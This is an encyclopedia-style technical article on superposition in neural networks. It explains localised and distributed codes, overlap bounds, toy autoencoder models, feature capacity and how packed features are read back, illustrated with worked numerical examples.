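# Superposition and the robustness of localised and distributed representations in neural networks

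## Features, directions, and the difference between localised and distributed codes

An artificial neural network uses superposition when it stores features of its input along overlapping directions in a way that lets later computation recover their values. This allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, because when features overlap there is no simple list of what each neuron represents. It also matters for robustness, because features that share neurons can interfere with one another.

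Researchers proposed superposition to explain why polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are common in trained networks. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data with known features and showed that superposition occurs in them. Its role in large language models is less settled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

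### One small layer

In a layer of two neurons, each neuron outputs one number for each input, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector, *h*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it has a value for each input. Suppose the inputs are texts and the layer represents two features: whether the text is French (value *f*₁) and whether it mentions a dog (*f*₂). A value of 0 means the property is absent, and larger values mean it is more strongly present.

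A feature direction is the vector that a feature adds to the activation vector, scaled by the feature's value. With directions *w*₁ and *w*₂,

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂.

If the French feature has the direction (1, 0) and the dog feature has the direction (0, 1), a French text that mentions a dog in passing, with *f*₁ = 1 and *f*₂ = 0.5, produces the activation vector (1, 0.5). This is a localised code because each feature has its own neuron. The same formula applies to larger layers with *m* neurons and *d* features, where only the *k* features active on a given input contribute to the sum.

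The formula relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be a weighted sum. A feature's value can itself be a complicated function of the input; for example, whether a text is French depends in a complicated way on its letters. In support of the hypothesis, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and that adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour as expected. They also list counterexamples, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

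A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last definition, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Toy examples avoid the difficulty because their builders choose the features. In a trained network, researchers must first find the features, and any claim about overlap depends on how well they have done so.

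A readout is any procedure that estimates a feature's value from the activation vector. The simplest is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with the weights collected in a readout vector *v*. For French in the small layer, *v* = (1, 0) returns exactly *f*₁. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the general case for feature *i* as

*v*·*h* = (*v*·*wᵢ*) *fᵢ* + Σ (*v*·*wⱼ*) *fⱼ* + *v*·*ξ*,

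where the sum runs over all the other features. The term in *fᵢ* is the signal. The sum is interference, or cross-talk: the contribution of other active features to this feature's readout. The symbol *ξ* stands for whatever the features do not account for, such as noise.

### Rotation and overlap

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes French to (0.71, 0.71) and dog to (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. The same French text now produces the activation vector (0.35, 1.06). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, and inspecting them one at a time would not reveal either feature cleanly. The layer has still lost no information. The directions remain at right angles, and readout vectors that point along them recover the original values, up to rounding, with 0.71 × 0.35 + 0.71 × 1.06 = 1 for French and −0.71 × 0.35 + 0.71 × 1.06 = 0.5 for dog.

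The rotated layer has a distributed code, in which each feature's direction involves many neurons (here, two). A rotation can change how the features' directions sit relative to the neurons, and so whether each lies along one neuron or several. It cannot change whether the directions overlap, because it preserves every angle between them.

Adding a third feature to the localised layer, "the text is a question", with value *f*₃ and direction (0.71, 0.71), creates overlap. The French readout now returns *f*₁ + 0.71*f*₃, so an English question with *f*₃ = 1 gives a French reading of 0.71. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other, so some overlap is unavoidable with three features. Overlap can also occur when no feature is spread across neurons. If French has the direction (1, 0) and dog has the direction (−1, 0), both lie along the same neuron and interfere completely.

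| Code in two neurons | Feature directions | Does each direction lie along one neuron? | Do directions overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | French (1, 0), dog (0, 1) | Yes | No |
| Rotated by 45° | French (0.71, 0.71), dog (−0.71, 0.71) | No | No |
| Third feature added | French (1, 0), dog (0, 1), question (0.71, 0.71) | All except question | Question overlaps both others |
| Opposite signs on one neuron | French (1, 0), dog (−1, 0) | Yes, but the same one | Yes |

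Definitions of superposition differ. Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation superposed when no linear map can undo the mixing of its features, which happens whenever features outnumber neurons. Shi and colleagues require that each feature's direction overlap at least one other and that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. Two features at 60 degrees to each other in two neurons meet Shi and colleagues' definition but not that of Elhage and colleagues. Like Shi and colleagues, this reference defines superposition by overlap and recovery, as the storage of features along non-orthogonal directions from which their values can still be recovered, typically with more features than neurons. The rotated code is not in superposition under either definition, however polysemantic its neurons look.

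Rotation is harmless only where later computation treats all directions alike. This is roughly true of a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that its layers read from and add to. But many layers apply a function to each neuron separately, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a text that only mentions a dog, a ReLU changes the rotated code from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The readouts then return 0.5 for French and 0.5 for dog. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with neurons during training.

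The incentive does not always prevent polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose although the network had enough neurons for every feature. The forum post on polysemanticity describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural way to do this is to approximate the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and subtract one from the other. A neuron then fires when either number is large, so it appears to mix two concepts, although the problem has only two dimensions and involves no superposition. The post's author has no demonstration of this in a real model, and expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition and other causes each contribute in a trained network.

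### The classical account

The contrast between localised and distributed codes is much older than the work on superposition. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. They also made clear that such patterns need not interfere with each other. There is no interference when the patterns are orthogonal, as they are in the rotated layer.

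If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of the chimpanzee pattern, the change carries over to gorillas to the extent that the gorilla pattern is similar. This is generalisation when the items are related, but it does harm when they are unrelated, which Hinton and colleagues call interference. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) returns to this point for language models, arguing that overlap between two features should not be treated purely as noise if it reflects a relation in meaning.

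The chapter's main efficiency argument concerns coarse coding, in which each neuron responds to a broad range of inputs and the ranges overlap. For example, each of *n* neurons might switch on when a dot falls inside its own circular zone of a plane. A local code would use small zones that do not overlap. With large overlapping zones, a single active neuron locates the dot only roughly, but the combination of active neurons locates it precisely, because only a small patch lies inside exactly those zones. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern changes at every zone boundary it crosses, and the number of boundaries grows with *n* and the zone radius *r*. In a space of *D* dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*D*−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32. A local code's accuracy grows only as the *D*th root of *n*.

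Coarse coding works only when the features present at one time are sparse, a condition that recurs throughout the later work on superposition. If several dots fall inside the same zones, the pattern no longer shows which combination of dots produced it. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the spacing between dots that are present at the same time.

They extended the argument to arbitrary associations, where local codes seem strongest. In their model each middle-layer neuron responds to a whole set of words and sends input to every element of meaning that belongs to any word in the set. An element switches on only if all the active middle neurons support it. Suppose that a word activates *u* middle neurons, that each set contains *s* words, and that a proportion *p* of words has a given element of meaning. The probability that this element switches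 on by mistake is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*s*−1))^*u*.

With 10 active neurons, each shared by 20 words, this probability is about 1 in 40 million when 1% of words have the element and about 86% when 20% do. Heavy sharing therefore does almost no harm in the sparse case but makes the code unusable in the dense case.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words, with connections among the meaning neurons that suppressed stray elements, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one middle neuron typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas removing a neuron from a local code would have lost one word entirely. Connectionists call this graceful degradation. Some errors were still large. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

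Later writers found that "distributed" was being used for several different properties. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, follows the philosopher Tim van Gelder in separating codes that merely use many neurons per item from codes that use the same neurons for several items. Resistance to damage comes from using many neurons per item. Van Gelder called the sharing of neurons "superposition", which can mislead a modern reader because the rotated code is superposed in his sense but not in the sense used here.

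### Composition and superposition

In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023), who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, divides the old concept of distributed representation differently. He sets rotation aside as a trivial kind of distribution and argues that the rest contains two strategies, composition and superposition. His examples, taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, use coloured shapes and neurons that are either on or off.

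With four colours and four shapes, a local code gives each of the 16 combinations its own neuron. This code needs many neurons but is flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together, and a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. A semi-local code needs only eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. This is composition, because the code represents a green square using the separate features green and square. However, a red circle shown with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. Hinton and colleagues had called this the binding problem.

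A dense code gives each of the 16 combinations its own on-off pattern over four neurons. Olah calls this maximal superposition. It cannot represent two objects at once, and in general no weighted sum of the neurons can identify a colour. Thorpe's remaining code is a mixture that composes a colour with a shape but spreads each over shared neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square.

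These examples show that "localised" is relative to a choice of features. The semi-local code is localised for colours and shapes but distributed for objects. The local code raises a related problem for interpretability. A weighted sum of its neurons can detect red by adding up those for red things, but Olah sees no reason to say that the code contains a feature "red".

Olah's argument that the two strategies compete rests on counting patterns. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2^*m* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2^*n* patterns to distinguish the combinations, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same layer can distinguish 2^*m* items, although retrieving them takes a nonlinear readout. Four neurons can therefore represent four freely combining features or 16 mutually exclusive ones. On Olah's account, a code gains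 room for more features than neurons largely at the expense of generalisation to new combinations, and vice versa, although people sometimes credit distributed codes with both.

Sparsity allows a compromise. If at most a few features are active at once, most combinations never occur, and their patterns are free for other uses. Choosing 2 active features out of 100 gives 4,950 possibilities, which 13 on-off neurons could label, whereas 100 would be needed if any combination of features could occur. This count shows only that there are enough distinct patterns, not that the features can be usefully read out from them. It also assumes that neurons are either on or off. A neuron with unlimited precision could in principle carry any amount of information, as Hinton and colleagues pointed out, so for graded activations the argument needs a limit on precision.

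### Fuzziness and stability

This reference uses two more terms, neither standard in the literature, to describe how well a readout works. Fuzziness is the spread of a feature's readout around its true value caused by interference in an unperturbed network. Stability is how little a readout, or the network's output, changes under a perturbation of a given size. Stability in this sense is unrelated to the "feature instability" in Barez and colleagues' survey and the "seed instability" in Shi and colleagues' survey, which concern whether repeated training runs of a feature-finding method find the same features.

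A weighted-sum readout can be fuzzy without being unstable, because fuzziness and instability have different causes. If a perturbation *δ* alters the activation vector, the readout shifts by *v*·*δ*, where *v* is the readout vector. This shift does not depend on the other features. For a perturbation of a given length, the largest possible shift is that length times the length of *v*.

The layer with three features is fuzzy and stable. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1. The French readout, *v* = (1, 0), then returns 0 or 0.71 for texts that are not French and 1 or 1.71 for texts that are, depending on whether the text is a question. This is a poor estimate, but because *v* has length 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the readout by at most 0.1, just as it would without the third feature. If the next layer needs only a yes or no, a threshold at 0.85 gives the right answer in all four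 cases, and no perturbation shorter than 0.14 can change it. With graded values the threshold would no longer be reliable, because a reading of 0.9 could come from a largely French statement or from a question with a little French in it.

A readout can be both crisp and fragile. Consider two features again, now with directions 10 degrees apart, French at (1, 0) and dog at (0.98, 0.17). The readout vector (1, −5.67) is at right angles to dog, so it returns the French value without interference. But to cancel so much overlap, the vector has to be 5.76 long. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore shift the readout by 0.58, more than half the difference between a French text and any other.

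Stability also depends on the kind of perturbation. The localised code and its rotated version have readout vectors of the same length, so small noise of equal strength in every direction affects them equally. However, deleting the first neuron removes the French feature from the localised code and only weakens it in the rotated one.

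## How more features than neurons fit into one layer

The directions *wᵢ* of all *d* features are the columns of a matrix *W*, which has *m* rows, one for each neuron. The weighted sum that gives the activation vector is then *h* = *Wf*, where *f* is the list of feature values.

A second matrix, the Gram matrix *G* = *W*ᵀ*W*, records how the directions sit relative to each other. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product *wᵢ*·*wⱼ*. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and the other entries are their overlaps. For directions of length 1, an overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The code with French at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and question at (0.71, 0.71) has the Gram matrix

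| | French | Dog | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Question | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

Reading every feature along its own direction returns *W*ᵀ*h* = *Gf*, so each row of *G* contains the weights that one feature's readout gives to all the feature values. For example, the question readout returns the question value plus 0.71 times each of the other two values. All the readouts would be exact if *G* were the identity matrix.

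### How much overlap is unavoidable

When *d* is larger than *m*, *G* cannot be the identity. The identity has *d* non-zero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain directions), but *G* has at most *m* because *W* has only *m* rows. This difference sets a minimum on the total overlap.

Suppose that every direction has length 1. The diagonal of *G* then adds up to *d*, and so do its eigenvalues, because the two sums are always equal. A fixed total spread over at most *m* numbers has the smallest sum of squares when all *m* are equal. Each eigenvalue is then *d*/*m*, and their squares add up to *m* × (*d*/*m*)² = *d*²/*m*. The squared eigenvalues also have the same sum as the squares of all the entries of *G*, of which the diagonal contributes *d*. The overlaps must supply the rest:

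Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)² ≥ *d*²/*m* − *d* = *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*,

where the sum runs over all *i* ≠ *j* and so counts each pair twice. Changing the readout does not avoid this minimum. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for any linear readout that returns each feature's own value with weight 1.

The total reaches its minimum when the eigenvalues are equal, which means that the directions cover the space evenly. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5. The French, dog and question code has a total of 2 because its directions all lie within one quarter of the plane. Spacing them 120 degrees apart makes every overlap −0.5 and lowers the total to the minimum.

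The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average. Dividing the total by the *d*(*d* − 1) terms in the sum and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

largest |*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*| ≥ √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1))).

A set of directions attains the bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. The three directions at 120 degrees are an example. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its theory on these frames because they make *G* as close to the identity, entry by entry, as its limited number of nonzero eigenvalues allows.

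For five directions in a plane, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, which a regular pentagon reaches. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so its squared overlaps add up to 1.5. The Welch bound on the largest overlap is 0.61, but no arrangement can reach it because five lines through a point in a plane always include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, which forces an overlap of at least 0.81 in magnitude.

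Overlaps can be much smaller in a wide layer. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound only requires the largest overlap to be at least 0.03. Random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√1,000, or 0.032, although the largest of their 50 million overlaps would be about 0.18. But each direction's squared overlaps with the other 9,999 add up to at least 9 on average, nine times its own squared length. Packing in this many features is therefore useful only if few are active at once.

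Random directions come close to the minimum interference, so training may not be the reason a trained layer does too. Borobia and colleagues measured average squared interference as a multiple of the minimum, using the best linear readout for each set of directions. Random sets scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. They also scored 40 published decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. All 40 scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, higher than random sets of the same shape. The excess measures how unevenly the features share the space. When the autoencoders were fitted to a randomly initialised copy of the language model, the excess largely disappeared, with scores of at most 1.0065. It therefore seems to come from what the language model had learned.

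### Why nearly orthogonal directions are plentiful

Adding features hardly raises the Welch bound. In 1,000 dimensions, it rises from 0.030 for 10,000 features to 0.032 for a million, and it never exceeds 1/√*m*. The bound therefore permits very large sets of features with small overlaps, and a simple argument using random directions shows that such sets exist.

The overlap of two random directions is a sum of *m* small products, one per neuron, which are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel. The probability that its size exceeds a tolerance *ε* is at most 2 exp(−*mε*²/2). There are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs among *d* directions, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is below *d*² exp(−*mε*²/2). If *d* is at most exp(*mε*²/4), this bound is at most 1, so some set of *d* directions must keep every overlap within *ε*. The number of directions can therefore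 grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

With a tolerance of 0.2, the argument guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 reduces the guarantee for 1,000 dimensions to only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, for the same exponential growth. Shi and colleagues point out that small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a decoder can recover the values when many directions are added together.

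### The toy model

These results show what can fit into a layer. To find out what a layer learns to represent during training, Elhage and colleagues used a network small enough to inspect every direction. Its inputs are artificial lists of feature values. Each value is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version the features are independent.

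The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The encoder computes *h* = *Wf*, squeezing *d* values into *m* neurons. The decoder computes

*f̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

where *b* is a list of learned offsets, or biases, one for each feature. The decoder is "tied", meaning that it uses the encoder's own directions. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

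Σ *Iᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̂ᵢ*)²,

averaged over many inputs. The weight *Iᵢ* is the feature's importance, which stands for how much a real network would gain from representing it accurately. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version without the ReLU.

A network with two neurons and five features of decreasing importance represented more of the features as sparsity increased. When features were usually active, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and shrank the directions of the other three to zero. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A linear version of the network never represented more features than it had neurons.

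The ReLU makes the difference because it changes the price of overlap. In the linear version, the loss behaves like

Σ *Iᵢ*(1 − |*wᵢ*|²)² + Σ *Iⱼ*(*wⱼ*·*wᵢ*)²,

where the second sum runs over *i* ≠ *j*. The first sum falls as more features get directions of length 1, while the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. When a single feature is active with value 1, adding the ReLU changes the second sum to Σ *Iⱼ* ReLU(*wⱼ*·*wᵢ* + *bⱼ*)². Negative overlap then costs nothing, because the decoder replaces the negative readout with zero, which is the right answer for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps in the same way, at the price of also shrinking the readouts of active features.

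Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for two features that share one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and their directions are 1 and −1. The decoder is right unless both features are active, when they cancel and it returns 0 for both. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected loss is 2*p*². Keeping one feature and always returning 0 for the other gives an expected loss of *p*, so sharing has the lower loss whenever *p* is below 1/2. The toy model's bias lets it output the dropped feature's average value instead of 0, which reduces the loss from dropping a feature and lowers the threshold to 1/3.

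To map the transitions, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of sparsity and relative importance for two features and one neuron. The results fell into regions with sharp boundaries, where training either dropped the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or gave it the neuron to itself. They also calculated the loss of each of these three solutions and found that the best one switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for the version without biases, that revealed a further region not covered by these solutions. When both features are important and usually active, the best solution can give them the same direction, with weights near 0.71, even though they are uncorrelated.

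### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The arrangements are easiest to see when all features are equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 such features and 30 neurons. As sparsity increased, the number of neurons per represented feature fell unevenly, staying close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity levels where the features formed opposite pairs.

To see how individual features shared the space, they calculated a quantity for each one that they called its dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity:

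*Cᵢ* = |*wᵢ*|⁴ / Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)²,

where the sum runs over every feature, including *i* itself. Capacity is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others and falls as overlaps grow, so it acts as the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than *m*.

In an opposite pair, each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle the capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and in a pentagon it is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The capacities of the trained features clustered around these values and a few others.

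| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlap between two features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 or −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | Several values | 3/8 |

In each row the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, so the arrangement uses all the available space. The French, dog and question code leaves some space unused, because its capacities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2 add up to 1.83 out of a possible 2.

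The pairs, triangles and tetrahedra have only negative overlaps, which the ReLU can remove when one feature is active. In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, and opposite pairs reach that limit. This may partly explain why pairs were so common. Representing more than two features per neuron requires some positive overlap, as in the pentagon, and helps only when features are even sparser.

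Larger models often combined small arrangements in separate subspaces at right angles, so features in different arrangements did not interfere. For example, a triangle and a pair can occupy three dimensions, with each feature in the triangle taking up 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair 1/2. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) identifies these arrangements from the eigenvectors of the matrices of feature directions, without referring to individual neurons, and claims to fully characterise the geometries in this toy model.

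It is unclear how far these shapes extend to other networks. Elhage and colleagues thought they were at least partly specific to the toy model, and even there the shapes depend on the features being alike. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon sparser than the rest, the others moved towards it and took up some of its space. Once it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement dropped it and became two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite later experiments in which features differed in frequency and only the more frequent ones had directions resembling an equiangular tight frame.

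### When sharing pays

Sparsity favours sharing in the toy model, but the reason is clearer in a model that Scherlis and colleagues could solve exactly. Their network has to compute something rather than store its inputs. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, Σ *vᵢxᵢ*², in which *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is then

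(*κ* − 1) Σ (|*wᵢ*|² − *vᵢ*)² + 2 Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)²,

where the second sum again runs over *i* ≠ *j*. The first part measures how badly the network gets the features' own contributions wrong. The second is twice the total squared overlap, and it penalises products of two features that appear in the network's output but not in the target. The constant *κ* is the average fourth power of a feature's value, known as its kurtosis when the variance is 1. It is large for features that are usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A high *κ* therefore makes it more important to represent each feature and less important to avoid overlap.

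The best solution gives each feature more capacity until the gain from adding a little more falls to a common cut-off, *λ*, which is set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. Features with importance above *λ* get a full dimension, those below 2*λ*/(*κ* − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. At *κ* = 3, the value for a normal distribution, the two limits meet, so no features share. When *κ* is 3 or less, it is optimal to give the *m* most important features a dimension each and drop the rest.

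Making a feature sparser raises its kurtosis. If the feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are uniform around zero, *κ* = 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.1, *κ* is 18, and features share if their importance lies between about 12% and 100% of the cut-off. The exact threshold is specific to this model and does not transfer directly to Elhage and colleagues' network, whose feature values are never negative and so do not average zero. But when Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of both models with several activation functions, they found the same general pattern, with abrupt changes for dense features and a region of sharing for sparse ones.

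The geometry differed more, with the quadratic model placing all the sharing features in one large block rather than in many small ones. This matters for interpretability because small blocks can be rotated so that each neuron responds to only a few features, while every neuron in a large block is likely to respond to many.

### Features that occur together

These calculations all assume independent features, but properties of real text tend to occur together. In simple cases, Elhage and colleagues found that training placed two features that always appeared together at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction. It placed features that never appeared together in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

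*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) used the statistics of real text instead, which gave realistic correlations between features that were still known. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network was the tied ReLU autoencoder from the earlier toy model.

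When words occur together, overlap can help to rebuild them. The decoder's value for word *i*, before the ReLU, is

|*wᵢ*|²*fᵢ* + Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)*fⱼ* + *bᵢ*.

If |*wᵢ*|² is only 0.3, the word's own signal supplies 30% of the correct value. Words that usually accompany it can supply the other 70% through positive overlaps. If the correlations are so strong that the inputs vary in only *m* independent ways, a linear autoencoder can use interference to supply exactly the missing part. Real text is close to this case but does not reach it, so the ReLU still has errors to remove.

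This solution also needs smaller weights. Representing *d* features separately, with directions of length about 1, requires a total squared length of about *d*, while the ideal linear solution requires only *m*. Narrow layers and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should therefore encourage networks to exploit correlations. As predicted, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names, in the experiments with 200 neurons. The clusters faded at 800 neurons but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

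The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, matching the way neighbouring months occur together in the text. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a mention of December helped to reconstruct "Christmas". A passage naming every month did not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions from around the circle nearly cancelled out.

This help makes the readout of a word depend on the words that usually appear with it. The surnames of the Beatles and the word "Beatles" were reconstructed fairly well in real passages, with more than half of their variance explained, but hardly at all when presented alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. This dependence could become a weakness if the correlations between words changed, because the interference would no longer match the missing signal.

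Many words in the same network relied on the ReLU instead. In a model with 800 neurons, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates, and they tested only tied autoencoders.

They also show that an orderly shape can arise without superposition. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The embeddings still contained a map of the country because the task required each city's two coordinates. A linear readout recovered these coordinates for cities it had not been fitted to. The map came from two features with graded values, rather than from many city features represented in overlapping directions.

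## How the value of a packed feature is read back

Later computation can use a packed feature only if it can recover the feature's value, and its success depends on the readout as well as on the directions. As before, a weighted sum with readout vector *v* splits into signal, interference and noise:

*v*·*h* = (*v*·*wᵢ*) *fᵢ* + Σ (*v*·*wⱼ*) *fⱼ* + *v*·*ξ*.

The gain, *v*·*wᵢ*, is the factor that multiplies the signal, and a gain of 1 returns the feature at its true size. Shrinking *v* reduces the signal and the interference by the same proportion, so only the ratio between them matters. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three directions at 120 degrees, where the largest interference weight of a linear readout is always at least half the gain. Shortening the readout vectors to a tenth or a twentieth of their usual length keeps every interference weight at or below 0.05, but scaling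 each reading back to a gain of 1 returns the largest weight to 0.5.

If the features are independent, each with variance *σ*², the interference has variance *σ*² Σ (*v*·*wⱼ*)², which measures how imprecise the readout is. If feature values are never negative, the interference can also have a non-zero average, but subtracting a constant from the readout removes it.

If each neuron carries independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the noise in the readout has standard deviation *s*|*v*|, where |*v*| is the length of the readout vector.

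A common score for a readout is *R*², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains:

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature).

A perfect readout has an *R*² of 1, and always guessing the feature's average gives 0. If there is no noise and the *d* features are uncorrelated and equally variable, they vary in *d* independent ways, and a linear readout of *m* neurons can reproduce at most *m* of these. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that the average *R*² cannot exceed *m*/*d*. For 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, the limit is 0.1, however rarely the features are active.

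### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example of two features sharing one neuron also shows how much a nonlinear readout can gain. French and dog have the directions 1 and −1, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and each is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The ReLU readout returns ReLU(*h*) for French and ReLU(−*h*) for dog. The best linear readout for French is *p* + *h*/2. With *p* = 0.05, the four possible texts give these results:

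| Text | Probability | *h* | French by ReLU | French by best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| French only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Dog only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout errs only when both features are active and cancel, so its mean squared error is *p*². The variance of a feature that is 1 with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

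*R*² = 1 − *p*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

This is about 0.95 at *p* = 0.05 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01.

The best linear readout scores 0.5 at every *p*. A weight of 1 on the neuron would read French at full strength but give −1 for every dog text. The best weight is one half, which loses half the signal and keeps half the interference. Making both features rarer reduces the variance of the signal and the interference in the same proportion, so the score does not change. The ReLU readout scores higher when *p* is below 1/3.

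Prieto and colleagues use this difference to define two kinds of superposition. A packed feature is in linear superposition if some linear readout reaches an *R*² of at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a chosen tolerance. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout does. With *ε* = 0.1, the French and dog pair is in non-linear superposition whenever *p* is at most 0.09.

The same pair can be in linear superposition if the features are correlated. If every text were either French or about a dog, but never both, *h* would equal 2*f*₁ − 1, and the linear readout (*h* + 1)/2 would return the French value exactly. The directions would still overlap completely, but one neuron would be enough because each feature's value would determine the other's.

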